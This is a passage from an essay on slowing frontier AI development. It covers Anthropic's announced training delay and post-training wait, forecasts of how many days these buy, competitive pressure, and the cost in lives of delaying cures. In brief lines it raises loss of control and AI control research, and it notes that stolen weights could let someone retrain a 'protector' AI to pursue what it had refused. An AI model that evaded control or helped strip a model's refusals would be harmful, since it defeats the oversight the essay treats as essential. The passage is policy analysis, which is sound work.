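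History gives some support to both sides. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause lasted until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. Three decades after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, there is no credible report of a cloned human. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite broad agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and very few people have been tempted to copy him. One violation was tolerable for gene editing, but the first person to break an agreement about one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin could end civilization.

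### What one developer's restraint buys

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic then tried slowing down by itself, through two voluntary measures that Amodei announced at the end of November in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

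The first was a delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic began training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files anyone would need to run a copy. The second is an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

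The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run waits.

The 14-day wait would gain more if Anthropic kept applying it to one model after another. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives separate estimates made with the AI Futures Project's model.

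| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60-day or longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

(Lifland's figures in the last column are for waits of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock's is for exactly 60.) The delays don't simply add up from one model to the next, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the plan, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much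 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would gain about four months. Their figures come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain, but the actual gain would have to be at least three times as long to give Amodei even one extra year.

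The training delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the days it gains. Security matters a good deal to the argument about protectors, because someone who stole a protector's weights could retrain it to pursue whatever it had refused to, and the original's restraint would then offer little protection. Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether the company had just finished training some models and would have turned to other work anyway.

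Competition limits how long any one company can delay a dangerous discovery. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading developer refuses to pursue a dangerous line of research and an American rival is three months behind, the refusal delays the discovery by about three months. If every American company refuses, the delay is up to a year. Respirators made in advance might reach people in that time, but lamps for the world's most crowded buildings would take about ten years.

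In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far to slow AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Much of this dispute is about losing control of AI, which alignment would prevent. But rivalry would put the same pressure on a protector's principals, because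 competitors would gain the profits or weapons that the principals had given up.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it is sometimes sensible for people today to leave the choice of what to discover to a future protector. For example, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, there is little point in spending much more on searching by hand. But they identify two kinds of problem that people shouldn't leave until later.

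Some problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help. A somewhat less capable AI might help a terrorist make a virus, or help a small group seize control of a country. A later superintelligence might be unable to undo the seizure, because the group would control that superintelligence too. People can sometimes postpone such a problem instead of solving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system until a superintelligence has had time to advise on how to govern the settlements. A similar agreement would suit physics experiments at energies that nature has never reached, since hardly anyone would lose much by waiting.

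Other opportunities will disappear early. Governments are now setting the first rules on autonomous weapons, and early rules can last. The last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and superintelligent advice might not make the negotiators much faster. Political leaders and company bosses also serve for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may make most of the important decisions about it.

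Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. Two rivals might therefore agree to share before the race is over, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. Similarly, a state that doesn't know whether it will be first to develop a new weapon has a reason to sign a ban, but it may lose that reason once its own laboratories pull ahead.

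Their most surprising suggestion is that faster progress now could make the later explosion slower. If researchers find the easy improvements in AI software early, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once, so institutions might find it easier to manage the fastest period and adapt to it. But the first dangerous capabilities would also arrive sooner. Speeding up now therefore makes most sense for hazards whose defences depend on help from AI, and least for those whose defences depend on slow construction or treaties.

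Christiano developed the training method that Nielsen blames for speeding up the race. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had already accepted that solving AI control is just "delaying the inevitable" when it comes to the need for global coordination. If humanity never learns to manage destructive technologies, solving AI control will still leave it facing the next one.

Nielsen would agree with that, but Christiano concludes that working on AI control is still very valuable. Whether Christiano is right depends on what people do with the delay. Solving control first makes coordination easier if aligned AI helps states negotiate and verify treaties, but harder if it mainly helps each state build weapons. Control also matters even if coordination comes first, because institutions that can restrain people might fail against a superintelligence with aims of its own.

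### The price of waiting

People also die when cures are delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and this is one of his reasons for wanting to slow AI down rather than stop it.

By a rough estimate that counts only people alive today, delaying all superintelligent research by a year would save more lives than it would lose if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that the research would eventually prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, so a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. Extinction would kill about eight billion people.

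That threshold is probably too high, since most people who die of disease are old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of a catastrophe would. Cures for ageing would change this. Counting future generations would lower the threshold enormously.

A year's delay also means another year of existing state risks. At McAleese's figure of 0.003 per cent a year, that adds about 240,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the 30 million from missing cures. At the 0.1 per cent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it adds about eight million. On these assumptions, most of the expected deaths from waiting come from missing cures.

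Delaying only the dangerous research would lead to far fewer deaths. If medical progress came equally from 50 lines of research, postponing one of them for a year would lead to about 600,000 deaths. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000. A good substitute treatment would reduce the number of deaths further. But if the protector couldn't tell which of ten lines was dangerous and had to postpone them all, the number would rise to six million.

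Patients and their families would know which treatment the protector was holding back, but nobody could identify the people who had survived because the delay prevented a catastrophe. If the protector kept its reasons secret to avoid spreading the dangerous idea, its principals would have to defend the delay to those families without explaining it.
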